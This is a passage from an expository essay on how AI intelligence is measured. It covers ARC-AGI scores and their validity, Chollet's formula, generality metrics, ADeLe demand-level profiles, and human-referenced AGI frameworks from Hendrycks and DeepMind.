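| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
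| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation gives costs for a whole run of this version, not per task. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model's two runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. With the Standard harness, more reasoning made runs cheaper. At its medium reasoning setting, the model scored only 38.6 percent and cost $48,000 because it made many more moves.

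### Does ARC measure what the definition defines?

The score on the first two versions is the percentage of puzzles solved, and doesn't take P, E or GD into account. Chollet had no figure for the generalisation difficulty of any puzzle. In 2019 he listed this gap among the test's weaknesses and admitted that nobody had established the test's validity. He planned to estimate each puzzle's difficulty from human results and see whether the estimates agreed with the formula.

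Chollet argues that the test's design holds constant the quantities his formula would measure. Every test-taker gets the same few examples, needs only Core Knowledge, and faces puzzles that neither it nor its developer has seen. If P and E were equal for everyone, the percentage solved would be a reasonable stand-in for efficiency. But language models have had far more training than the design allows for. Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test, which seems to rule out every model at the top of the table.

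The formula might rank systems quite differently. It counts only relevant information, so a model would lose much more for having practised on a million similar puzzles than for having read a million novels, which would matter little. Vakde argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that ARC is still far from solved if we measure how much a system can learn from the puzzles alone. His small model, which learned from nothing else, solved 44 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles and 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2's. By Chollet's definition it could be more intelligent than a model that scores 95 percent, but nobody can do the calculation needed to check.

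Generalisation difficulty is also an awkward fit for the puzzles. Chollet didn't expect the simplest program that fits the examples to work reliably on the test grid. But *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that searches for the rule that best compresses the examples. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 each. The program has some built-in assumptions, so it only approximates the simplest rule in the formula's sense. Still, its successes suggest that some puzzles have a generalisation difficulty near zero, and the formula would give almost no credit for solving them.

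ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the definition because its score counts actions, which penalises a player that needs a lot of experience within the game. The designers also used a practical version of relative complexity to check that the games were new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. But the score still leaves out everything a model learned before the game began, and a model can reason for any length of time between moves. The score also mixes learning with planning, since it also counts the moves that carry out a finished plan.

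### What the rising scores showed

The foundation thinks AI systems succeeded on the first two versions of ARC for two reasons. One is a real advance, since reasoning models could adapt to new puzzles and earlier language models mostly could not. The other is practice, since a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not. In one of its checks, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, which is widely available online, but not that it had seen the private puzzles.

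ARC-AGI-1 requires much less general ability than Chollet had hoped. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC data, in about four hours on one graphics chip. The model can do nothing except ARC puzzles, so a score of 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 is poor evidence of broader ability. It solved about 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2, which is evidently harder to pass with narrow skill. However, Chen's 91.25 percent also came from a system built for the competition.

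The results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of a change in AI. The scored games are private, the designers made them unlike existing video games and unlike each other, and the models that now play them efficiently are general products. By contrast, The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness tailored to one game, scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter accounts for a good part of the latest scores, but Fable 5.2 reached 81.2 percent without it, whereas no model had managed 1 percent at launch. Developers may have trained on many invented games in a similar style, and the scores can't rule that out. Even so, I think most of the gain is a real improvement at working out unfamiliar rules.

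The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and describes the tests as measuring the gap that remains between AI and people. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will focus on inventing new ideas. Each version targets something that the AI of its day did badly, so scores of 95 percent on one version and 1 percent on the next are not points on a single scale. The series can't supply a unit that stays the same as tests become too easy.

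## Ability profiles instead of a single score

Universal intelligence, the C-test and Chollet's formula each produce a single number, which makes sense if ability is a single quantity, like height. If ability is more like climate, which varies in both temperature and rainfall, a single number is less suitable because ranking climates requires deciding how many millimetres of rain are worth one degree. A profile avoids this kind of decision by reporting each ability separately.

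### Can we rank all minds on one scale?

Realists about intelligence think we can rank humans, animals and machines on a single scale, at least roughly. Pluralists think any such ranking reflects the choices of whoever made it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend pluralism in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They find the realist picture in the work of Nick Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Bostrom described machines that start far below the human baseline, reach it, and eventually pass the combined intellectual capability of humanity. Kurzweil expected narrow AI to become steadily broader. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion" also depend on a single scale, because intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it is a quantity.

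The best argument for realism is that some rankings don't depend on how we weight different tasks. If one system does at least as well as another at every task and better at some, it ranks higher whatever the weights. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, comes close to meeting this condition. Abilities also tend to be correlated in people and, so far, in language models, so a large gap between two systems should remain under most reasonable ways of combining their scores.

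Pluralists can reply that many comparisons are much closer than that, and in those cases the choice of weights decides the ranking, as it did for Ann and Ben on the C-test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any model that assigns a system an intelligence of 3.56, another about equally plausible model will give a very different figure.

The choice of weights would matter less if a single capacity produced all these abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one does. They see no clear reason to group solving verbal puzzles with recognising objects in a cluttered room or grasping something with five fingers, both of which take extremely complex processing. They also object to using people as the standard, because people learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic and have very little working memory.

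"Strange intelligence" is their name for a combination of strengths and weaknesses unlike any found in people. A strange system may be superhuman in one field and subhuman in another. Even in its best field, it may combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make. The idea builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" systems, which far exceed people in some applications and fall far short in others. If AI is strange in this way, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence.

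Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument works well against a precise universal score, but less well against rough comparisons. They themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Similarly, health has no uniquely correct formula, but doctors can tell that one patient is much healthier than another.

### Separating capability from generality

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed splitting general intelligence into capability, which is how much difficulty a system can handle, and generality, which is how evenly it succeeds at tasks of the same difficulty. Unlike *g*, both can be calculated from a single system's results.

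The tester first plots the share of tasks the system solves at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality is highest when the curve looks like a cliff, so that the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. If H is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves, counting each level of difficulty equally, then

spread = √[capability × (2H − capability)]

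generality = 1 / spread

For a perfect cliff, H is exactly half the capability. The spread is then zero and the generality infinite.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of word puzzles and number puzzles, with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10. An all-rounder solves every puzzle up to difficulty 5 and none above it. A specialist solves every number puzzle and no word puzzles.

| | All-rounder | Specialist |
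| --- | --- | --- |
| Share solved | 100% up to difficulty 5, then none | 50% at every difficulty |
| Capability | 5 × 1 = 5 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| Average difficulty of solved puzzles | 2.5 | 5 |
| Spread | √(5 × 0) = 0 | √(5 × 5) = 5 |
| Generality | Infinite | 0.2 |

The calculation gives the specialist a low generality score even though the tester never sorted the puzzles into word puzzles and number puzzles. However, a system that solved a random half of the puzzles at each difficulty would get the same score, so low generality can also indicate unreliability.

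If every system were perfectly general and one difficulty scale applied to them all, a more capable system would solve everything that a less capable one could, and the realists would be right. To see how far real systems are from this, the researchers rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1. It is 1 for the all-rounder and 0 for the specialist, and a system that did better on hard tasks than on easy ones would score below zero.

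People averaged 0.31 on a set of 23 mazes and 0.45 on letter series from the original C-test. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions did very well on the letter series but were less general than most people, because they solved some hard series and failed easy ones that followed a different kind of pattern. In a picture-recognition test, people had both higher capability and higher generality than macaques and six neural networks. Machines scored as more general than people on the exercises with Good and Evil, where Q-learning and people had earned almost equal rewards.

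Rats had low generality in a test of memory for up to 72 odours. For most of them, success depended only slightly on how many odours they had to remember. Psychologists often score this kind of test by counting an animal's correct responses before its first error, as if memory worked perfectly up to a limit and then failed, but most of the rats had no such limit.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also looked for a version of Spearman's "law of diminishing returns", which states that the general factor is weaker among more able people. More capable systems were usually no less general. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for people on the letter series. The only clear exception was among programs that classify flowers, and it appeared with only one of two ways of measuring difficulty.

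The same flower programs show a limitation of the measure. Most of them can only sort irises into three species by petal and sepal size, yet their average generality was 0.75, far above the figure for people solving mazes. Generality describes how even performance is within one test, and it depends heavily on how well the tester's measure of difficulty predicts success.

### Rating a task on eighteen scales

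A question about medicine and a logic puzzle can be hard for quite different reasons. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, therefore replaced the single difficulty with 18 demand levels. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and Hernández-Orallo is one of its authors. It rates every task from 0 to 5 or above on each of these scales:

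- Eleven cognitive abilities: attention, understanding language, expressing ideas, forming abstractions, identifying relevant information, monitoring one's own reasoning, knowing what one doesn't know, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and spatial reasoning.
- Five areas of knowledge: everyday life, and the formal, natural, social and applied sciences.
- Two features that make a task harder without calling for more ability: atypicality, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which is how long it takes.

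A nineteenth rating gives the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75 percent for a question with four options.

Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three examples of it. For example, in a well-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The levels are meant to reflect how rare it would be for a person to succeed, with success about ten times rarer at each level than at the one below. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions of 63 kinds from 20 benchmarks.

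One of these was a medical question about a 58-year-old man. These are its ratings, from the supplement by Zhou and colleagues:

| Demand level | Scales |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Understanding language, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, monitoring reasoning, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
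| 1 | Expressing ideas, knowing what one doesn't know |
| 0 | The other five scales |

To measure a model's knowledge of applied sciences, the researchers plot its success rate against how much of that knowledge the questions require. A question counts at a given level only if none of its other demands is higher. The medical question counts at level 5 for applied sciences but not at level 4 for natural sciences, because a model could fail it for lack of medical knowledge.

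As in C-test ONE, a model's ability is the level at which a curve fitted to its results passes 50 percent. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions.

The supplement includes a simple formula for comparing an ability a with a demand d:

chance of meeting the demand = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Llama has about a 57 percent chance of meeting the medical question's demand of 4 in natural sciences. If its ability in applied sciences were 4, it would have only a 27 percent chance of meeting the demand of 5. Someone comparing the two profiles would expect the model to fail for lack of medical knowledge.

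Each profile uses only one model's results, so, unlike an IQ or a factor score, it stays the same when a better model comes out.

### What the profiles showed

The researchers profiled 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, whose overall scores ranged from 10 percent for Babbage-002 to 84 percent for OpenAI's o1. How much a model knew depended mostly on its size. Models that reason at length before answering were, as expected, better at logical and quantitative reasoning. They were also better at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. Even a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters showed these gains. In both model families where the researchers compared sizes, the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest.

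The profiles also help explain why some papers report that language models can reason and others that they can't. One of the DeepSeek models, with 14 billion parameters, got these results on four tests that supposedly measure reasoning:

| Test | Score | Main demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 90.5% | Low on nearly everything |
| OlymMATH Easy, competition mathematics | 61.8% | Reasoning mostly around level 3 |
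| GPQA, graduate-level science | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning mostly at level 4, sometimes 5 |

This model's reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. It could do the reasoning in the first test easily, and the last test was close to its limit. Someone who saw only one of these scores could have concluded that it reasons well or that it hardly reasons at all, depending on which one they saw.

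Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the 20 benchmarks measure what their makers claim. They required a benchmark's average demand on each claimed ability to be at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1 so that it includes easy and hard questions. The average demand on everything else had to be below 2. No benchmark met both conditions. Questions in a civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning varied more in how much knowledge of applied and social sciences they required than in how much logical reasoning they required. TimeQA, which is meant to test reasoning about the order of events, met the first condition only for everyday knowledge.

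These are useful warnings, but the conditions are strict and the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems, fails partly because it requires people to identify relevant information, which is surely part of being good at olympiad mathematics. A benchmark containing only very hard questions would also fail for lack of variety, even if it was an excellent test for very strong models.

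### Predicting success on new questions

For each model, the researchers trained a separate random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to predict whether the model would answer a particular question correctly. Each forest was trained on that model's past successes and failures, and its only inputs were the question's 19 ratings.

They compared it with two black-box predictors, whose inputs have no obvious meaning to a person. One was a random forest that used a numerical summary of the words in the question. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained to predict success from the question.

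The main measure of accuracy was AUROC, the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Perfect prediction scores 1. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question.

On new questions from familiar kinds of task, the 19 ratings averaged 0.84, about the same as the trained Llama model. On new kinds of task, the ratings scored 0.81, the Llama model 0.79 and the word summary 0.74. When the researchers held back entire benchmarks, the ratings fell to 0.75 and the scores of both black boxes fell much further. The ratings also gave more realistic probabilities, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. The Llama model was off by 4 points even on familiar tasks. Training the Llama model took around 300 hours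 on a graphics chip, while the forest needed about four seconds of computing per model once the ratings existed.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks. That figure seems to come from the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions and applies to familiar kinds of task.

The supplement also tests predictors that use fewer ratings:

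| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For the last row, GPT-4o rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. Using this rating alone gave about four-fifths of the full method's improvement over guessing on new benchmarks. This gives some support to a moderate realism, since a single ordering of tasks works fairly well for 15 different models. The detailed ratings still do better everywhere. But all the questions were in text and had easily checked answers, so the comparison leaves out vision, grasping and most of the other abilities pluralists have in mind.

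The ability profiles are better at explaining results than at predicting them. The random forest, which gives the best predictions, works directly from the demands and doesn't use the profiles. Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting success from the profiles alone, by applying the simple formula to every scale and averaging the results. This gave an AUROC of 0.76, with probabilities off by about 11 points, even though the method had the advantage of using abilities that came from the same set of questions.

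### Where the method is weak

A language model, GPT-4o, does all the rating. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 examples themselves and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The five raters' agreement with one another before discussion averaged 0.83. But some of GPT-4o's ratings were badly off. It gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the human consensus was 0, presumably because the subject is biology. The human check is weakest for the hardest questions, some of which were beyond the raters' expertise.

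The choice of rater seems to matter little, as long as the rater is a capable model. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions instead of GPT-4o, the overall predictions were almost as good. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and it was the most predictable of them with either rater, which suggests that its predictability doesn't come from rating questions by how hard it finds them itself.

A more serious problem is that the highest abilities are extrapolations, because the battery has few good questions at level 5 or above and o1 already solved most of the battery. The researchers also anchor the curve with an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume every model fails. Predictions were less accurate for o1, the strongest model. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, its AUROC on new benchmarks was only 0.67, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o. Much stronger models have come out since, and measuring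 them would require harder questions and new levels.

Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. But the raters only sorted questions into six ordered categories, and nobody has yet calibrated the levels. Treating the ability scores as ordinal is safer, though they may approximate a stronger type of scale.

The profiles also don't show how abilities combine. The DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming abstractions. If a typical OlymMATH Hard question demands 4 of each, the simple formula gives chances of 62, 57 and 55 percent. Their average is 58 percent, but the model solved only 13.3 percent of the questions. If a question requires all three abilities and they fail independently, we should multiply the chances, which gives about 20 percent. The comparison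 is rough because some questions demand 5 and all of them need mathematical knowledge, but it suggests that meeting several demands near a model's limit at once is much harder than the profile implies. A random forest can learn how abilities combine from data, but a person reading the profile would have to guess.

Questions that combine several demands can distort the measured abilities. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of the level-4 science questions that need little mathematics and 20 percent of those that also need level-4 mathematics. Both kinds are used to measure its knowledge of science, because neither has a demand above 4. If 80 percent of the questions are mathematical, the model solves 34 percent overall and its science ability seems to be below 4. If only 20 percent are mathematical, it solves 76 percent and its science ability seems to be above 4. A profile therefore depends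 on which questions the testers collected, even if it doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

The list of abilities draws mainly on human psychology, along with research on animals and AI. In a 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues say they left out some human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, because these reveal little about AI systems. They don't assume that people and machines share the same structure of abilities, and they expect to add new scales. But they require every scale to make sense to people, so the scales could miss whatever makes a task hard for an unfamiliar kind of intelligence. For example, a model may answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rephrases it slightly. The rubrics would normally give both versions the same ratings, so the method can't predict which one the model will get wrong.

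## Scoring AI against the range of human ability

Zhou and colleagues require every scale to make sense to people. Other researchers go further and score AI against human performance, which means giving up on a measure that applies to every possible mind. In 2007 Shane Legg wanted a score that needed no population of test-takers, and by 2026 he had co-authored one of these human-referenced proposals. Unlike universal intelligence, they can be used to compare an AI system with a person. Researchers must first choose which people to use, and the main candidates so far are a well-educated adult, a sample of adults who finished secondary school, and everyone alive.

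### A percentage of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which psychologists built from over a century of factor analyses of people's test scores. The model places broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning, below *g*, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this model.

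The AGI score gives ten broad abilities 10 points each, so 100 percent means AGI:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | State the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
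| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal | 3 | 3 |
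| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and nothing in storing new memories. Both models scored zero out of four points for not inventing facts. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so its 57 percent score doesn't represent current AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. A tester can therefore use new questions when the old ones leak, but two testers may reach different totals for the same model.

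### How equal weights hide a weakness

Suppose one system scores 90 percent on all ten abilities, and another scores 100 percent on nine of them and zero on long-term memory storage. Both have an AGI score of 90 percent. The second might do better in an exam, but anyone working with it on a long project would have to explain the project again every day. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example of a system with a score of 90 percent and "amnesia", and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

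*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average with a family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ability scores, the general formula is

average = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + ... + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give the weakest abilities more influence, and as p approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. GPT-5 gets 57 percent at p = 1 and 49 percent at p = 0.5, but its geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero. GPT-4's geometric mean is also zero, so the geometric mean shows none of the progress between the two models. The measure uses the area under the curve of these averages over a range of p, which avoids choosing a single value but still requires choosing the range.

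Each ability is also weighted internally. Planning is worth one point of the hundred, and so is moving a mouse pointer quickly. The CHC model doesn't require these weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that no one can pass a system by choosing the abilities it is good at. It also distinguishes the CHC model, which originated independently, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them. The evidence for the model comes from people, so it doesn't show that 57 percent is the right total for a machine. The usual doubts about measurement invariance also apply.

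### Placing a system among people

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), reports where an AI system falls within a sample of people on each ability, but gives no overall score. Burnell and colleagues argue that existing tests lack robust comparisons with people. They divide cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

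A tester first gives the system several tasks for each faculty that vary in format and difficulty. The tasks should be private, so that no system has trained on them, and an outside party should check the tasks and results. A large sample of people then takes the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to high school in the United States. Finally, the tester works out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

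According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median on any faculty is likely to struggle with at least some real tasks, while one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, which is about typical for human tests, and scores were normally distributed, only 1 person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. About 1 in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten, so a sample of several thousand people would probably include nobody who did.

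The two frameworks also disagree about workarounds. A language model that can't store new memories can reread a very long record of earlier work, or look things up with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" because they hide a missing ability. They also object that rereading long records takes a lot of computation and eventually fails as the work stretches over weeks. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system achieves, however it does so, and test it together with its built-in tools. This seems fairer to machines, but it makes some tests hard to interpret. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its memory. Burnell and colleagues require, at a minimum, that people get the same tools.

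### Tests built since March 2026

The three profiles in DeepMind's paper are hypothetical, and the framework needed new tests before anyone could draw a real profile. DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle therefore opened a public contest with $200,000 in prizes. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in existing tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

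One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' company, Eros Innovation, states that they tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, but it gives no scores. The winners of the prize for executive functions describe their entry in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece from nocode.tech, reports that users of the forum Hacker News thought AI had written another of the grand-prize entries. It doesn't name the entry and offers no evidence beyond the users' opinions.

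Another contest entry, which *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes, does have published scores. It asks a model to draw up a staff rota, and compares the result with the best possible rota, which ordinary software can calculate. The size ranges from 105 slots to 3,360:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
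| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

Opus 4.6 comes last of these four on small and medium rotas but second on large ones. A single planning score or percentile would hide that difference. These scores measure how close each model came to a perfect rota, so placing the models in the human distribution would require a representative sample of adults to draw up rotas too.

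On November 24, DeepMind launched another test, Humanity's First Exam, with 544 prompts and a new contest for finding tasks that leading models still get wrong. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a test of reliability, and *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that it checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. Consistency matters because a model that answers a question correctly 99 percent of the time still has about a 10 percent chance of making at least one mistake in ten attempts. The March framework had already listed this randomness as a source of uncertainty in a system's profile.

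### Which humans?

Suppose 70 percent of university students can solve a problem but only 30 percent of all adults can. A model that solves half of such problems is below human level when compared with the students but above it when compared with all adults. The human success rate is also uncertain when few people are tested. If seven out of ten people solve a problem, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

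Baselines like these are common in AI research. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that researchers often use whoever is easiest to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found small samples, human results with no margin of error, and comparisons in which people and models had taken different sets of questions. Even a comparison with experts doesn't show how many people in the world could match the experts' score or the model's. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, for example, experts in the subject averaged about 70 percent and leading models 85 to 88 percent.

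### Calibrating a scale on everyone alive

Romero and colleagues propose using the whole world population as the reference. They start from ADeLe's rubrics, which rate how much of each ability a question demands, and try to work out how rare success is at each level. If p is the share of the world's people who would answer a question correctly, then

level = −log_B(p)

The base B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10 percent can answer is at level 1, and one that 1 percent can answer is at level 2. Level 5 means that 1 person in 100,000 would succeed.

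Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers collected results from five existing sources and kept only questions that need no pictures:

| Source | Who took it | Questions used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Schoolchildren aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 |
| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Mostly students, with an average age of about 25 and many in the United States | 25 |
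| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of Britain and the United States | 401 |

They then asked language models to estimate the missing results. One PISA question gives a formula that relates a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and pupils have to work out his walking speed. In the PISA sample, 19 percent got it right. They gave the models this figure with a description of the pupils and the question, and asked what percentage of the world's population would succeed under similar conditions. The models have to allow for differences such as age, schooling, forgetting and illness.

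The answer can't be checked directly, but a smaller version of the task can. The researchers gave five language models the success rate of one group, such as younger test-takers or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which they already knew. A useful comparison is with the crudest possible method, which assumes that the full sample did exactly as well as the group:

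| Test | Models' average error | Models' correlation with the true rates | Crude method's average error | Crude method's correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICAR | 3–4 points | 0.92–0.98 | 7 points | 0.95 |
| PISA | 9–11 points | 0.76–0.83 | – | – |
| TIMSS | 12–16 points | 0.53–0.71 | 13 points | 0.83 |

The models roughly halved the error on ICAR. On TIMSS, where results vary a lot between countries, they did no better than the crude method and were worse at ranking questions by difficulty. (The crude figures are averages over separate groups, so the comparison is approximate.)

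The TIMSS results also split countries into two clusters. In a cluster made up mostly of Western and English-speaking countries, including the United States, England and Australia, the correlation was about 0.59. In a cluster that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the estimates had almost no relation to how hard the questions were. Romero and colleagues see this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance from the models' training data grows, though Finland does not fit that explanation easily. Most of the world's people live outside the countries where the method works best.

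Extrapolating from a sample to the whole world goes further than anything these checks tested. For the TIMSS questions, the researchers report an average error of 9 points for one model and 43 to 45 points for the other four. The true world figures are unknown, so it is unclear what these errors were measured against, but they imply that the first model's estimates differed from the others' by at least 34 points on average.

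The scale is also logarithmic (base 10), so the same error in percentage points matters more for hard questions. Estimating a 50 percent success rate as 47 percent moves a question from level 0.30 to 0.33, while estimating a 4 percent rate as 1 percent moves it from level 1.4 to 2. Checking the top levels directly would require very large samples, since a group of 189 people will almost never include the one person in 100,000 who can solve a level-5 question.

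### What one level is worth

Zhou and colleagues had assumed that success becomes ten times rarer with each level on every scale. Romero and colleagues estimated a separate base for each ability, using the questions on which that ability was the highest demand. Raising the base to the third power shows how much rarer success becomes over three levels:

| Ability | Estimated base | Drop in success over three levels |
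| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | about 33,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | about 5,000 times |
| *Original assumption* | *10* | *1,000 times* |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | about 5 times |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | about 4 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | about 2 times |

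These bases depend on the language models' estimates, which contain errors, and each comes from a line fitted to at most five averages. On the social cognition scale, harder questions even came out as easier, probably because there were too few of them. The exact values therefore mean little, but the bases differ enough to cast doubt on using 10 for every scale. By these estimates, far fewer people reach level 4 in knowledge than in comprehension, so a profile that shows level 4 in both is less balanced than it looks.

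Romero and colleagues state that, once the scales are comparable, current AI compares better with people in knowledge than in other abilities. They list this among their contributions but publish no table of AI scores. The claim is plausible, since language models train on far more text than anyone could read, and GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge when it scored 0 for reasoning. But it still needs supporting scores, especially for attention, where the high base would put a system at level 4 even further ahead of most people.

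### Above the human range

All three yardsticks stop working somewhere above the level of the best people. Hendrycks and colleagues cap each ability at 10 points, and GPT-5 already scored 10 in mathematics, so a system that is better at mathematics can't score higher. The cap has the advantage of preventing superhuman mathematics from making up for amnesia. DeepMind's framework puts a system at the top if it beats everyone in the sample, by any margin. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring systems to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. They also point out that some systems have abilities with no human distribution, such as sensing distance with laser pulses.

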